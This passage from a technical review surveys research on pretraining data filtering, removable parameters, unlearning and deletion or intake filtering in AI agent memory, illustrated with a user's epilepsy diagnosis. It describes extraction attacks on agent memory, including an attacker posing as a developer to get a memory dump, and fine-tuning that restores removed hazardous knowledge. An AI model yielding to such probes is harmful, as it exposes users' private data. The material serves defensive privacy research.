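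| Withheld subject | Parameters | Tokens to catch up after filtering | Tokens to catch up after RMU unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 254 million | 85–92 million | 13 million |
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million, with RMU applied on top of filtering |

On biology, the filtered models needed six to seven times as many tokens as the unlearned model. The medicine experiment doesn't allow this comparison, because its RMU model had also trained on filtered data.

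The low figure of 0.1 million tokens, about the length of a novel, is probably due in part to how the test was designed. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their models on articles from PubMed, a medical research database, and measured success on other PubMed articles. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, the unfiltered model had already trained on the same kind of article. Neither figure measures how soon a model could give competent medical advice, but the range, from 0.1 million to more than 300 million tokens, is too wide for a single number to describe how long filtering lasts.

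Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to slow relearning. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had removed. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its predictions of other text were hardly worse. Their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed only three times as many tokens as with filtering alone.

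### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had a model write harmful and harmless ones. The best detector on these was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the harmful text a detector catches with how often the text it flags is harmful. Running it on all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

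Filtering with the small model lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the margin above guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model trained on the filtered data showed no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or harmless science. This is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* because the unfiltered model had little of the hazardous knowledge to begin with, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore it.

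One of the researchers' filters failed. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on what the small model had flagged, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filter. The researchers suspect it failed because real documents differ too much from the invented ones on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done well. A developer who tests a filter for agent memory on invented conversations could be misled in the same way.

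### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, later developed selective gradient masking, a method that lies between filtering and deletion. It is a newer version of gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024. Gradient routing controls which parts of a model learn from which data, so that developers can later remove the parts that hold forbidden knowledge.

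1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the forbidden subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads (components that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
2. A classifier sorts the documents into forbidden, safe and unlabelled, with uncertain cases in the last group.
3. When the model trains on a forbidden document, it uses all its parameters to predict the text. The software then calculates the gradient, which gives the change each parameter should make, and sets it to zero outside the reserved part. The update is (∇θ_forget, 0), where θ_forget stands for the reserved parameters, so only they learn from the document.
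4. When the model trains on a safe document, the software switches the reserved part off. The other parameters learn to work without it.
5. Unlabelled documents update everything, as in ordinary training.
6. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

In the fifth step, forbidden documents that the classifier missed can change any parameter, but once the reserved part has specialised in the subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from them. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as forbidden and leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have kept what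 it learned from all of them.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of performance on other subjects, and relearning it took 92 million tokens, the same as with the strictest filter. The method needed about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. However, the researchers used small models and measured only how well the models predicted text.

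In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects by giving an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider can switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, without training a filtered model for each group of customers.

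The full model learns from the forbidden text, so the method can't help a company that has no legal basis for training on Dana's chat. It suits dangerous subjects better, because some users have good reason to want the full model.

### Missed documents and lost harmless ones

Critics object that no classifier can cleanly separate forbidden documents from the rest. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Discarding the harmless ones may also hurt a model's performance more as training budgets grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which concerns filters for quality rather than safety, finds that with enough computing power, training without a filter can work best.

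Filtering smaller pieces of text reduces this loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual medical words and phrases from the model and kept the rest of each document. A news report about farming could stay in the training data without its sentence on food poisoning. This method removed as much medical knowledge as dropping whole documents, with less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. They also found that a poor classifier can still filter usefully if developers set it to flag more text, though this removes more harmless material.

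When some training data is unlabelled, removable modules work better than filters. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data. After they removed the relevant modules, their model predicted forbidden text only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained with filtering did as well as the ordinary model 85% of the way through.

### Can a model work out what is missing?

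A capable model might reconstruct withheld knowledge from the remaining data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could affect them more. Rosati and colleagues add that safe data can support a forbidden task even if the filter misses nothing.

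In experiments so far, however, filtering has become more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford found this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's predictions of medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the ratio was about one thirtieth. Roland and colleagues found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while large models also learn the details of a subject, which they can get only from texts on that subject.

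These experiments are good evidence about recall but weak evidence about inference, because they tested how well models predicted text and answered short questions, not whether models could derive a withheld result over hours of reasoning. Leading models are also far larger than the ones tested. The risk that a model will infer withheld information also depends on what the filter removes. A model would struggle to deduce which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment, but it could much more easily derive a method that follows from textbook principles.

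Filtering also seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained after filtering out toxic text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that tendencies like toxicity, unlike precise facts, don't depend on a small set of documents. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead uses removable parameters during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. When the system detects unintended behaviour, it updates only the removable part, at double strength.

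### Mistakes found after training

If a developer discovers after training that the filter missed something, the strict remedy is to retrain the model without it. Removable modules avoid retraining only if the developer anticipated the subject and reserved parameters for it.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for already trained models. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX measures how often each expert is used for forbidden text and for general text, then copies the experts whose use for forbidden text exceeds their use for general text by the widest margin. It trains only the copies on forbidden text and only the originals on general text, then deletes the copies. A light round of RMU follows, to remove remaining forbidden knowledge.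 On Qwen3.5, the full procedure lowered the WMDP biosecurity score from 83.2% to 32.4% and the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%.

After a further 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX model scored 42.8% on the biosecurity questions, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. When REX was used on another model, Intern-S2, the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. These comparisons overstate REX's resistance to fine-tuning, because Jin and colleagues reattached the removable experts during fine-tuning to absorb forbidden knowledge, then removed them again. Someone who fine-tunes the public version doesn't have those experts.

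These methods don't help much if Dana asks a company in June to remove a chat it used for training in March. Reserving parameters for every user would be impractical, and REX needs a large body of text on the subject. For personal information, a simpler option is to filter by source and leave all user chats out of training. The company then doesn't need a classifier to recognise Dana's diagnosis, but it loses whatever the model could have learned from the chats.

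### Clean weights in an agent with memory and tools

An agent can use information in its context even if its weights lack it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biothreat questions with a model's help and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the passage. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passage. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

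O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an agent finds dangerous information through a search tool, a person could often have found it with the same tool. Private memory is different. An outsider can't look up Dana's epilepsy on the web, but an agent that reads about it in her memory store can repeat it in an email, even if no model has ever trained on her chats.

Conversely, a company might keep the diagnosis out of the agent's memory but save the raw chat and later train the next model on it. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens to catch up on medical text. But that result concerns a whole subject, and a model may well not memorise one sentence about one user. Memorisation is more likely if the training data also includes the agent's summaries and replies that mention the diagnosis.

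Filtering does have an advantage for models that developers update often. In *Deep Ignorance*, training a filtered model on unrelated text didn't bring back the withheld knowledge, whereas such training can undo unlearning. A developer can therefore keep updating a filtered model, as long as the same filter screens every new batch of chats and everything the agent has written from them.

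## Experiments on deleting information from agent memory

Deleting a fact from a memory store ought to be easier than making a model unlearn it. During 2026, several research groups tested this by planting secrets in an agent's memory, deleting them and trying to recover them. They often recovered the secrets. Their success rate depended on whether they had deleted only the message that stated the secret, that message and the records derived from it, or all of these and the other records that implied the secret.

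### Deleting only the original message

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in pairs. One agent received a message containing an invented secret code. Software then summarized the agent's memory, and the researchers deleted the message but kept the summary. The other agent, a control, went through the same steps with a neutral message. The researchers then asked both agents for the code.

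Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar names and wording. The comparators never gave the code, so the model wasn't guessing. When the memory contained only raw messages and no summary, the model never recovered the code after the message was deleted.

The "summary" in this experiment was all the messages joined together verbatim, so the test mostly measures whether a model will repeat a copy that the deletion missed. In a quarter of the cases, the code was split over several messages, and the model never gave it. In the other cases, the model gave the code 85–91% of the time.

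In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write real summaries, which leave things out. The researchers took 500 chat histories and hid three random codes in each, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829". They then played an attacker who could talk to the agent but not open its memory. The attacker asked for the code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or posed as a developer who needed a dump of the memory. The researchers also measured recall, the share of ordinary questions about earlier sessions that the agent answered correctly.

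| What the memory stores | Gemma 3 12B: recall | Gemma 3 12B: codes extracted | GPT-4o-mini: recall | GPT-4o-mini: codes extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key personal facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

Storing only summaries of key facts cut extraction by about 60% and lowered recall by about five points, though the loss for Gemma was two points or less on a stricter measure. With raw messages, retrieving six chunks instead of one raised Gemma's recall from 46% to 66%, but it also raised extraction from 47% to about 90%. Extraction stayed flat when the agent retrieved more summaries, because none of them contained the code.

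Summarising accidentally acted as an intake filter here, because a random code looks unimportant and tends to drop out. Summaries are meant to keep key personal facts such as a diagnosis, so we should not expect a 60% reduction for Dana's epilepsy.

Deleting a secret from the raw text, though, doesn't remove it from a summary that already contains it. In a smaller experiment with 50 cases, Chen and colleagues removed the codes from the raw text only. About 20% of the codes were still recoverable from the summaries, roughly the same share as when they deleted nothing.

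Each of three repairs brought this to zero. The software could rewrite the affected summaries from the cleaned messages. It could erase the code from every record, including summaries, and delete any entry left empty. Or it could replace each occurrence of the code with a tombstone, a marker such as "[REDACTED]".

These zeros are less impressive than the 20%. A search-and-replace that reaches every copy of a random code removes it completely, and no model could guess the code from the surrounding text. Zero failures in 50 cases is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The three repairs would probably give different results if the forbidden information were a diagnosis. Someone who read "Dana has [REDACTED] and needs a neurologist near the office" could narrow the diagnosis to a short list. Rewriting the summary could remove the whole sentence, but each rewrite needs another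 model call, and the model may mention the neurologist again if another message does.

### Recovery that a simple check would miss

Saleh and colleagues show that searching an agent's memory for a secret can be a misleading way to check that it was deleted. They used codes made of a region, a word and a number, stored the three labelled parts in separate records, and gave the model a public rule for joining them. Although the complete code appeared nowhere in the memory, Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 rebuilt it exactly in 62–99% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. A home address whose street, house number and town are in different notes would pose the same problem.

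When the number was missing, no model produced the complete code. But most replies still revealed the region and the word, so a test that counts only complete secrets would have scored the deletion as perfect.

Questioning the agent can also give misleading results. In one version of the experiment, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero, as if they had forgotten everything, although 77 and 78 of their 104 replies, respectively, contained the code. The instructions asked for the answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scoring program checked a different one. Anyone who audits a deletion feature should keep the raw replies and read some of them.

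### Secrets that other records imply

MemCut, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues built around their cut condition, covers secrets that survive without any copy or labelled part. It has 456 invented secrets in 15 conversations. Each conversation covers one to three months of work, family and social life in about 2,900 messages. On average, eight ordinary messages spread over eight sessions support each secret. No single message reveals the secret, but various combinations of two to five do.

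Zhang and colleagues measure recovery in two ways. For native recovery, which estimates what the assistant would reveal in use, they ask a question about the secret and let the memory system retrieve whatever it normally would. For residual recovery, which estimates what someone could work out from the store itself, they skip retrieval and give the same model every surviving record that came from the disclosure or the supporting messages.

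The questions have four options that differ in one detail, and the model may decline to answer. An answer counts only if the model also gets it right with the options in a different order. In a check with one of the models, it never recovered a secret from the question alone or from a conversation without the disclosure and the supporting messages.

The deletion had two steps. Software first removed the disclosure and everything derived from it. It then found the 20 messages that best matched the user's request, and a language model chose ten of those to also delete. Zhang and colleagues tried this with five memory designs and with four models, one each from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and MiMo families. The ranges below cover all four models.

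| Memory design | Native, disclosure deleted | Residual, disclosure deleted | Native, ten more deleted | Residual, ten more deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, word for word | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Whole sessions, word for word | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank (messages and daily summaries) | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori (messages rewritten as narratives) | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
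| LightMem (merged summaries, no raw text) | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

Deleting the disclosure made the assistants appear to retain less information than they did. In the single-message store, native recovery fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, while residual recovery across all five designs stayed at 85–99%. Deleting ten more messages lowered residual recovery only to 39–76%, although deleting the right five or fewer would have protected any of the secrets.

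The gap between native and residual recovery also grew after deletion. With DeepSeek and the single-message store, native recovery after the full cleanup was 10.3% and residual recovery was 44.3%. Ordinary questions therefore failed to reveal about 77% of what the model could still work out ((44.3 − 10.3)/44.3), compared with only 5–9% in that store before any deletion. A company that tests its delete button by questioning the assistant will be misled most just after a cleanup.

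Residual recovery is close to a worst case, because the relevant records have already been picked out of thousands and the right answer is among the options. Someone who stole Dana's memory store would have to know what to look for. That may not be much of an obstacle, because a conversation in MemCut averages 116,000 tokens, which many current models can read at once.

### Why a search misses the evidence

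The cleanup failed mainly because the search's 20 candidates included only about half of the supporting messages. Many irrelevant messages resembled the request more closely, so the search returned them instead.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on 144 of the secrets. Deleting all 20 candidates, instead of the ten that the model chose, still left residual recovery at 43–51% in the single-message store and LightMem, and at 66–72% in MemoryBank. It helped more to keep the limit at ten deletions and let the model choose from 60 candidates, which lowered residual recovery by 12.5–23.9 points. Across all these settings, the results closely followed a straight line:

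residual recovery (%) ≈ 13 × (8.2 − k),

where k is the average number of supporting messages deleted. Deleting four leaves about 55%. Each further one removes another 13 points, whatever the memory design or model.

In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that her company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. This follows from four facts: the company hired the firm, a woman owns the firm, she is married to a particular man, and that man is the chief financial officer. Two messages support each fact, so the cleanup has to delete both messages for at least one fact. The search ranked these messages between 3rd and 141st. The top 20 results included two of them, and the model deleted both, but they supported different facts, so each of those facts still had one message left. The top 30 included both messages about the hiring, but the model deleted only one.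 When given the top 50, it deleted both messages about the marriage.

Deletion worked least well on secrets that depend on a chain of people and firms, like the one in this example. From the first deletion step to the last, residual recovery of these secrets fell by 24 points on average, compared with 58 points for secrets that depend on adding up values, such as several payments that make up a debt. Zhang and colleagues suggest searching by name as well as by wording, because each message in the example is only one step from a person or firm in the request, but they didn't test this.

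MemCut probably overstates how hard many real deletion requests are, because its designers gave every secret many combinations of related details that are enough to reveal it. A door code usually has no such combinations. Dana's diagnosis, with its related appointments, tablets and questions about driving, is much closer to a MemCut secret. Nobody has yet measured how common such combinations are in real users' memories.

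### Following provenance

Saleh and colleagues used provenance to find every summary built from the deleted message, then rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. Recovery fell to zero in every test. They call this an idealised upper bound because their software had recorded every source of every summary. An ordinary memory system may have no such record, or its record may become incomplete when a model merges several notes into one.

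DeLLM, the chat system in the paper *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives the model at most five earlier messages with each question and records in a graph which of them were used for each reply. To delete a message, DeLLM follows the graph to find everything that depends on it.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano. In one test, 100 invented people each told the system ten facts about themselves and later asked it to remove one. Before the request, the system answered every question about that fact correctly. Afterwards it answered 2.5% correctly, close to the 1–1.7% for a model with no memory. An agent that kept the whole conversation and was only told to forget the fact still answered at least 96% correctly.

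A second test used the invented authors from TOFU, with their details supplied as chat messages. After deletion, DeLLM still answered 27.5% of the questions correctly with one model and 37.5% with the other. The same models scored 32.5% and 35% without memory, so the correct answers after deletion came from guessing, not from incomplete deletion.

Deleting by provenance also spares unrelated information. Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with a method that deletes every message whose embedding is similar enough to the request, using data about 20 of the invented people. With a fairly loose threshold, this method left 9% of the forgotten questions answerable and lowered accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. To forget as thoroughly as DeLLM, it had to delete so much that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%. No single threshold suited all the datasets.

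DeLLM can lower accuracy because the model sees only a few messages and sometimes lacks the one it needs. On a set of long human conversations, accuracy fell from 84% when the model saw everything to 79% with GPT-4.1-nano, and from 76% to 69% with GPT-5-nano. On the TOFU facts, the narrow context raised accuracy from 68% to 89% and from 82% to 84%. Small models may handle long contexts less well than large ones, so a large model might gain less.

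Summaries are hard to handle in this design, because every reply that used a profile depends on all the messages the profile was built from. Ohrimenko suggests rebuilding a summary from its remaining sources after a deletion, as in AfterDeleteBench, and including summaries in the context only when they are needed. She also recommends that the software show users what it will delete and ask them to confirm. That seems wise, because a request such as "forget where I live" could match far more or far less than the user intends.

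The graph doesn't connect a user's own messages to each other, such as "I live in Paris" and "I usually run next to the Seine". This has a large effect in MemCut, where residual recovery is still 85–99% after the initial deletion step uses complete provenance to remove everything derived from the disclosure. The same kind of deletion left nothing to recover in AfterDeleteBench, where the surviving information had all come from the deleted message. Finding independent evidence takes a search, and the searches tested so far miss about half of it.

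### When the weights hold the fact too

Deleting a fact from an agent's memory may not last if the model also learned the fact in training. The model can answer from its weights, and the agent can save that answer as a new memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning*. It can also happen from memory to weights, when a company trains a model on memories that still contain the fact.

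Synchronized backflow unlearning (SBU) clears the memory first so that the model can't relearn the fact from retrieved records while its weights are changing.

1. The software puts the identifiers of the deleted records on a blocklist, which the retrieval step checks before returning anything.
2. It follows a dependency graph to the derived records. It removes those with no other source and marks others as outdated.
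3. It deletes the original records and their embeddings, and rebuilds the search index whenever the blocklist exceeds 100 entries.
4. It then fine-tunes the model to minimise

L = L_retain + λ·T²·KL(p_θ ‖ p_random).

L_retain is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities p_θ on the forget set are from those of a randomly initialised model. λ weights that term, and the temperature T smooths both sets of probabilities. The aim is to leave the model uncertain about the forgotten questions instead of confidently wrong.

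Wang and colleagues tested SBU on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with questions from three medical datasets. When the model used the memory, its accuracy on the questions it was meant to forget fell from 68–84% to 14–30%, while its accuracy on the questions it was meant to retain changed by at most two percentage points. The complete agent forgot much less, and still correctly answered 73% of the MedQA questions it was meant to forget, compared with 89% before.

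Most of that drop came from changing the weights, which lowered accuracy to 74% on its own. Clearing only the memory lowered it to 86%. Another score measures how hard it is to tell whether a question was in the training data, with 1 as the ideal. That score was 0.83 after changing only the weights and 0.90 after doing both. But the test used public exam questions, and a medical model could answer many of them without having stored them. The remaining 73% accuracy may therefore reflect general knowledge, leftover traces of the deleted data, or both. Testing with private facts would give a clearer result.

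Wang and colleagues' formal definition requires removing every derived record, but their procedure keeps records that also depend on retained memories. A summary of Dana's week that mentions her diagnosis among other things could therefore survive unless the software rewrites it.

AUBench, from Lin and colleagues, gives a memory store and a search tool to models that have unlearned some of the authors in the TOFU dataset. With the memory store, the average score on questions about those authors rose from 19.9 to 26.5 for Qwen3-8B, and from 39.5 to 40.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. These increases might seem to show backflow from memory, and Lin and colleagues conclude that persistent memory can restore answers that unlearning removed.

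That conclusion holds only if the store contained those answers, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it did. A note on its overview figure states that the memory and search stores "contain no record of the forget entity." But the description of the search data lists records for all 200 authors, and in one example the agent with memory correctly gives the profession of a forgotten author's mother.

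The scores fit the note better. Averaged over both models, adding memory raised the score by about 22 points on retained questions but only about 4 on forgotten ones. If the store had covered both groups of authors equally, the gains should have been more similar. The small rise on forgotten questions could then come from answers that merely share more words with the correct ones, because the score measures only word overlap. In any case, Lin and colleagues never deleted anything from the memory, so AUBench offers no evidence about how well deletion works.

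### Records that stay in the store

Some systems leave the information in place and rely on the agent not to use it. *GATEMEM* (2026) tests this with assistants that many people share, in invented hospitals, offices, schools and households. In 763 of its 2,218 tests, someone has asked the assistant to forget a detail, and a questioner later tries to get it back. The assistant must respond as if it had no memory of the detail, so it fails if it reveals or confirms the detail or helps the questioner reconstruct it. The other tests check whether it answers legitimate questions and withholds information from people who aren't entitled to it.

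The overall score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F), where U is the share of legitimate questions the system answers properly, and A and F are its failure rates on access control and forgetting. A system with U = 0.8 and both failure rates at 0.2 scores 0.51. No system in the comparison did well on all three measures.

Putting the whole history into the prompt often gave the best overall score but used many tokens, while systems that retrieve selected memories still leaked deleted details. A model that reads the whole history sees both the detail and the request to forget it, and a capable model can obey that request, so the better score doesn't show that more was deleted. Ohrimenko's smaller models mostly ignored requests to forget.

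A more systematic way to hide a record is to mark it as no longer valid. Several memory systems do this when a new fact contradicts an old one, so that users can still audit the history. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examined whether agents keep using the marked records. In one scenario, an old rule allowed a company to send personal data to outside vendors, and a new rule forbade it. The researchers stored both rules, had an agent look up the policy, and recorded its decision. They used five memory systems, nine scenarios and nine models.

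Graphiti returned marked records along with current ones by default, and mem0 did so after the researchers switched off its default filter. Both ranked the revoked rule above its replacement in every scenario. The agents saw the text of the rules but not the marks, and took the forbidden action in 43% of trials. A filter that withheld marked records lowered this to zero in 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts lowered it only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which rule was outdated.

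The filter usually failed once agents began to write notes. Shen and colleagues took 356 runs on Graphiti in which an agent had followed the revoked rule, and saved each decision as a new record. Graphiti treated all 356 notes as current. With the filter on, the next agent took the forbidden action in 72% of runs, and an agent two steps later did so in 83%. The filter withheld the old rule but let through the notes that an agent had approved the same kind of request, because those notes were current.

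When the researchers passed the 358 decisions through Graphiti's ordinary process for extracting memories, it stored only 43 and marked 21 of those as superseded. The next agent took the forbidden action in 7.5% of runs, and an agent two steps later did so in 12.8%. How often information returns this way therefore depends heavily on how much an agent writes down. For an agent that keeps a log of its decisions, as many coding agents do, the rate is closer to the 72%.

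Dana's assistant could easily write such a note. Suppose it books her a train in May and records that she shouldn't drive because of her seizures. If she deletes her epilepsy diagnosis in June and the software doesn't trace it to the note about the train, the assistant can learn about her epilepsy again from that note in July.

### Blocking re-entry

A re-entry filter is meant to keep deleted information from being stored again. To recognise the information, the filter has to keep some description of what the user deleted.

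Saleh and colleagues used a keyed hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that software computes from a text and a secret key. When the user deletes a code, the system computes

h = HMAC-SHA256(key, attribute and value)

and stores h where neither the model nor the questioner can read it. Before saving any new memory, it computes the fingerprint of the proposed entry and refuses to save the entry if the result equals h. Nobody can work out the code from h alone.

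The filter blocked every attempt to save a deleted code again and let through all 20 harmless entries that resembled one. But it examines only what the agent is about to write, so it did not remove the code that was still in the summary. The model could read the code there and reveal it, both in that session and in a new one. The filter is therefore useful only after deletion has removed the derived records.

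The benefit of saving a recovered code for later sessions varied by model. When Qwen had recovered a deleted code, letting it save the code raised recall in a new session from 64 of 76 cases to all 76. Saving the code made little consistent difference for Mistral and Phi-3, probably because they could usually read it from the summary anyway.

An exact fingerprint works well for a code or a password but poorly for a diagnosis, which can be worded in many ways. Changing even one capital letter produces a completely different fingerprint, so the fingerprint of "Dana has epilepsy" would not match that of the note about seizures and trains. To catch rewordings, the filter would have to keep an embedding or a plain description of the diagnosis, and anyone who obtained either could learn much of what Dana had deleted.

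A keyed hash can also reveal a fact that has few possible values. Someone who holds both the key and h can compute the fingerprint of every known illness and see which one matches. This would take a computer less than a second. A long random password doesn't have this weakness. Under the GDPR, a company that keeps h in Dana's account and also has the key would probably still hold personal data about her health.

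SBU's blocklist reveals less because it contains only the identifiers of deleted records, but this also means it can't recognise Dana's diagnosis when it arrives in a new message with a new identifier. Sometimes the filter should let the diagnosis in. If Dana mentions her epilepsy again next year because she now wants help with her medication, silently refusing to store it would go against her current wishes.

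An intake filter that blocks all health information only has to recognise that category. It doesn't need a description of anything Dana has deleted, and it works whether or not she ever had a diagnosis.

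## Experiments on filtering information before it enters agent memory

An intake filter works in one of two ways. With selective admission, the software decides whether to store an item at all, and would leave Dana's diagnosis out of her assistant's memory. With substitution, it stores a placeholder or a vaguer version and keeps the real value elsewhere. For example, it might record that Dana has HEALTH_1, and a separate table would show that HEALTH_1 means epilepsy.

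### What admission filters look for

Memory systems already discard much of what they read, but mostly because it seems useless. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a typical example, A-MAC, which they describe in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*. It gives each candidate memory m a score:

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T.

U is a language model's estimate of how useful the memory will be. C measures how closely the memory's wording matches the conversation, which helps to catch invented facts. N measures how much the memory differs from existing ones. R measures how recent it is and halves about every 69 hours. T depends on the kind of information, and is high for preferences and statements about identity and low for passing states. The weights w add up to 1, and the software stores the memory if S reaches a threshold (0.55 in the experiments).

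On the LoCoMo conversations, A-MAC stored 97% of the memories labelled as worth keeping, but only 42% of what it stored had that label. Its F1 was 0.583, still higher than the next best system's 0.541. Removing T lowered F1 the most, to 0.476.

None of the five factors measures sensitivity, and the most influential one gives high scores to the kind of statement a privacy filter is meant to catch. "Dana has epilepsy" is useful, well supported and new, and it states a lasting fact about her, so A-MAC would almost certainly store it. Adding sensitivity as a sixth weighted factor wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a useful enough secret could still reach the threshold. Enforcing a prohibition requires a separate rule that blocks the item whatever its score.

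A health assistant can't block all health information, so choosing what to store is harder. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents HealthJev, which after each conversation sorts what it has learned. It adds a stable allergy to a lasting profile but keeps a passing symptom in a dated note. It uses a lesson about what works for the user, such as planning for late dinners, to update a reusable procedure. It leaves out anything unnecessary or inappropriate to keep.

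Li and colleagues tested the HealthJev memory system on 20 simulated users based on real hospital records, who each talked to the agent daily for 90 days. An AI judge gave HealthJev an average score of 0.668 out of 1, compared with 0.634 for the next best memory system and 0.510 for an agent without memory. The benchmark included 294 checks on how the agents handled information, such as whether they kept key medical facts and left out sensitive everyday details. However, the judge combined privacy with recall, accuracy and other qualities into one score, so it doesn't show how often HealthJev stored something it should have left out.

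HealthJev also has a small model, JevGate, that screens lessons from completed cases before the agent can reuse them. It checks whether a lesson is sound, not whether it is sensitive. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad lessons, its decisions matched the reference decisions 73.5% of the time. The software stores rejected lessons from individual cases but hides them from retrieval. This can stop a bad lesson from misleading the agent, but it wouldn't satisfy a rule against storing the information.

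### Placeholders made on the user's device

Substitution is meant to preserve some of the usefulness that an agent loses when a filter blocks information outright. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the substitution before a message leaves the user's phone or computer.

1. A small model on the device finds each sensitive phrase and gives it a type and a level. Level 1 covers ordinary preferences, which the software doesn't mask. Level 2 covers information that identifies a person, such as a name or email address. Level 3 covers information whose exposure could cause serious harm, such as a diagnosis, and level 4 covers passwords and other secrets that give direct access to an account or system.
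2. The device replaces each phrase at the levels the user wants to protect with a numbered placeholder that names its type, such as EMAIL_1. It saves the placeholder and the real value in a local table.
3. The cloud service writes memories, searches them and composes its answer using the placeholders.
4. The device puts the real values back into the answer before the user reads it.

In Dana's case, the cloud service would receive "My doctor says I have HEALTH_1". If its answer mentioned HEALTH_1, her phone would display "epilepsy" instead. The phone would use the same placeholder in later sessions, so memories about her condition would stay connected.

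The detector scored an F1 of 86.0% on the researchers' own test conversations and 94.5% on a set adapted from the PersonaMem-v2 benchmark. The best general-purpose models scored 78.4% and 92.2%. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which recognises only eight categories of personal information, scored 35.5% on the first set and 85.3% on the second.

Recall was 87.2% on the first set and 95.1% on the second. Users in the first set disclosed an average of 749 sensitive items each, so 87.2% recall would mean nearly 100 missed items per person. The true number may be lower, because the score also deducts points for items the detector found but labelled wrongly. The second set has fewer disclosures and is closer to ordinary use, but even there, recall is about the same as that of the hypothetical filter discussed earlier, which would let through at least one of ten independent mentions about 40% of the time.

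Chen and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness by having three memory systems process the protected conversations, then asking questions about the users. The table gives the share of correct answers on their own benchmark when the software protected levels 2 to 4.

| Memory system | No protection | Typed placeholders | Untyped placeholders | Permanent masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 38.7% |
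| mem0 | 68.6% | 67.9% | 63.9% | 26.8% |
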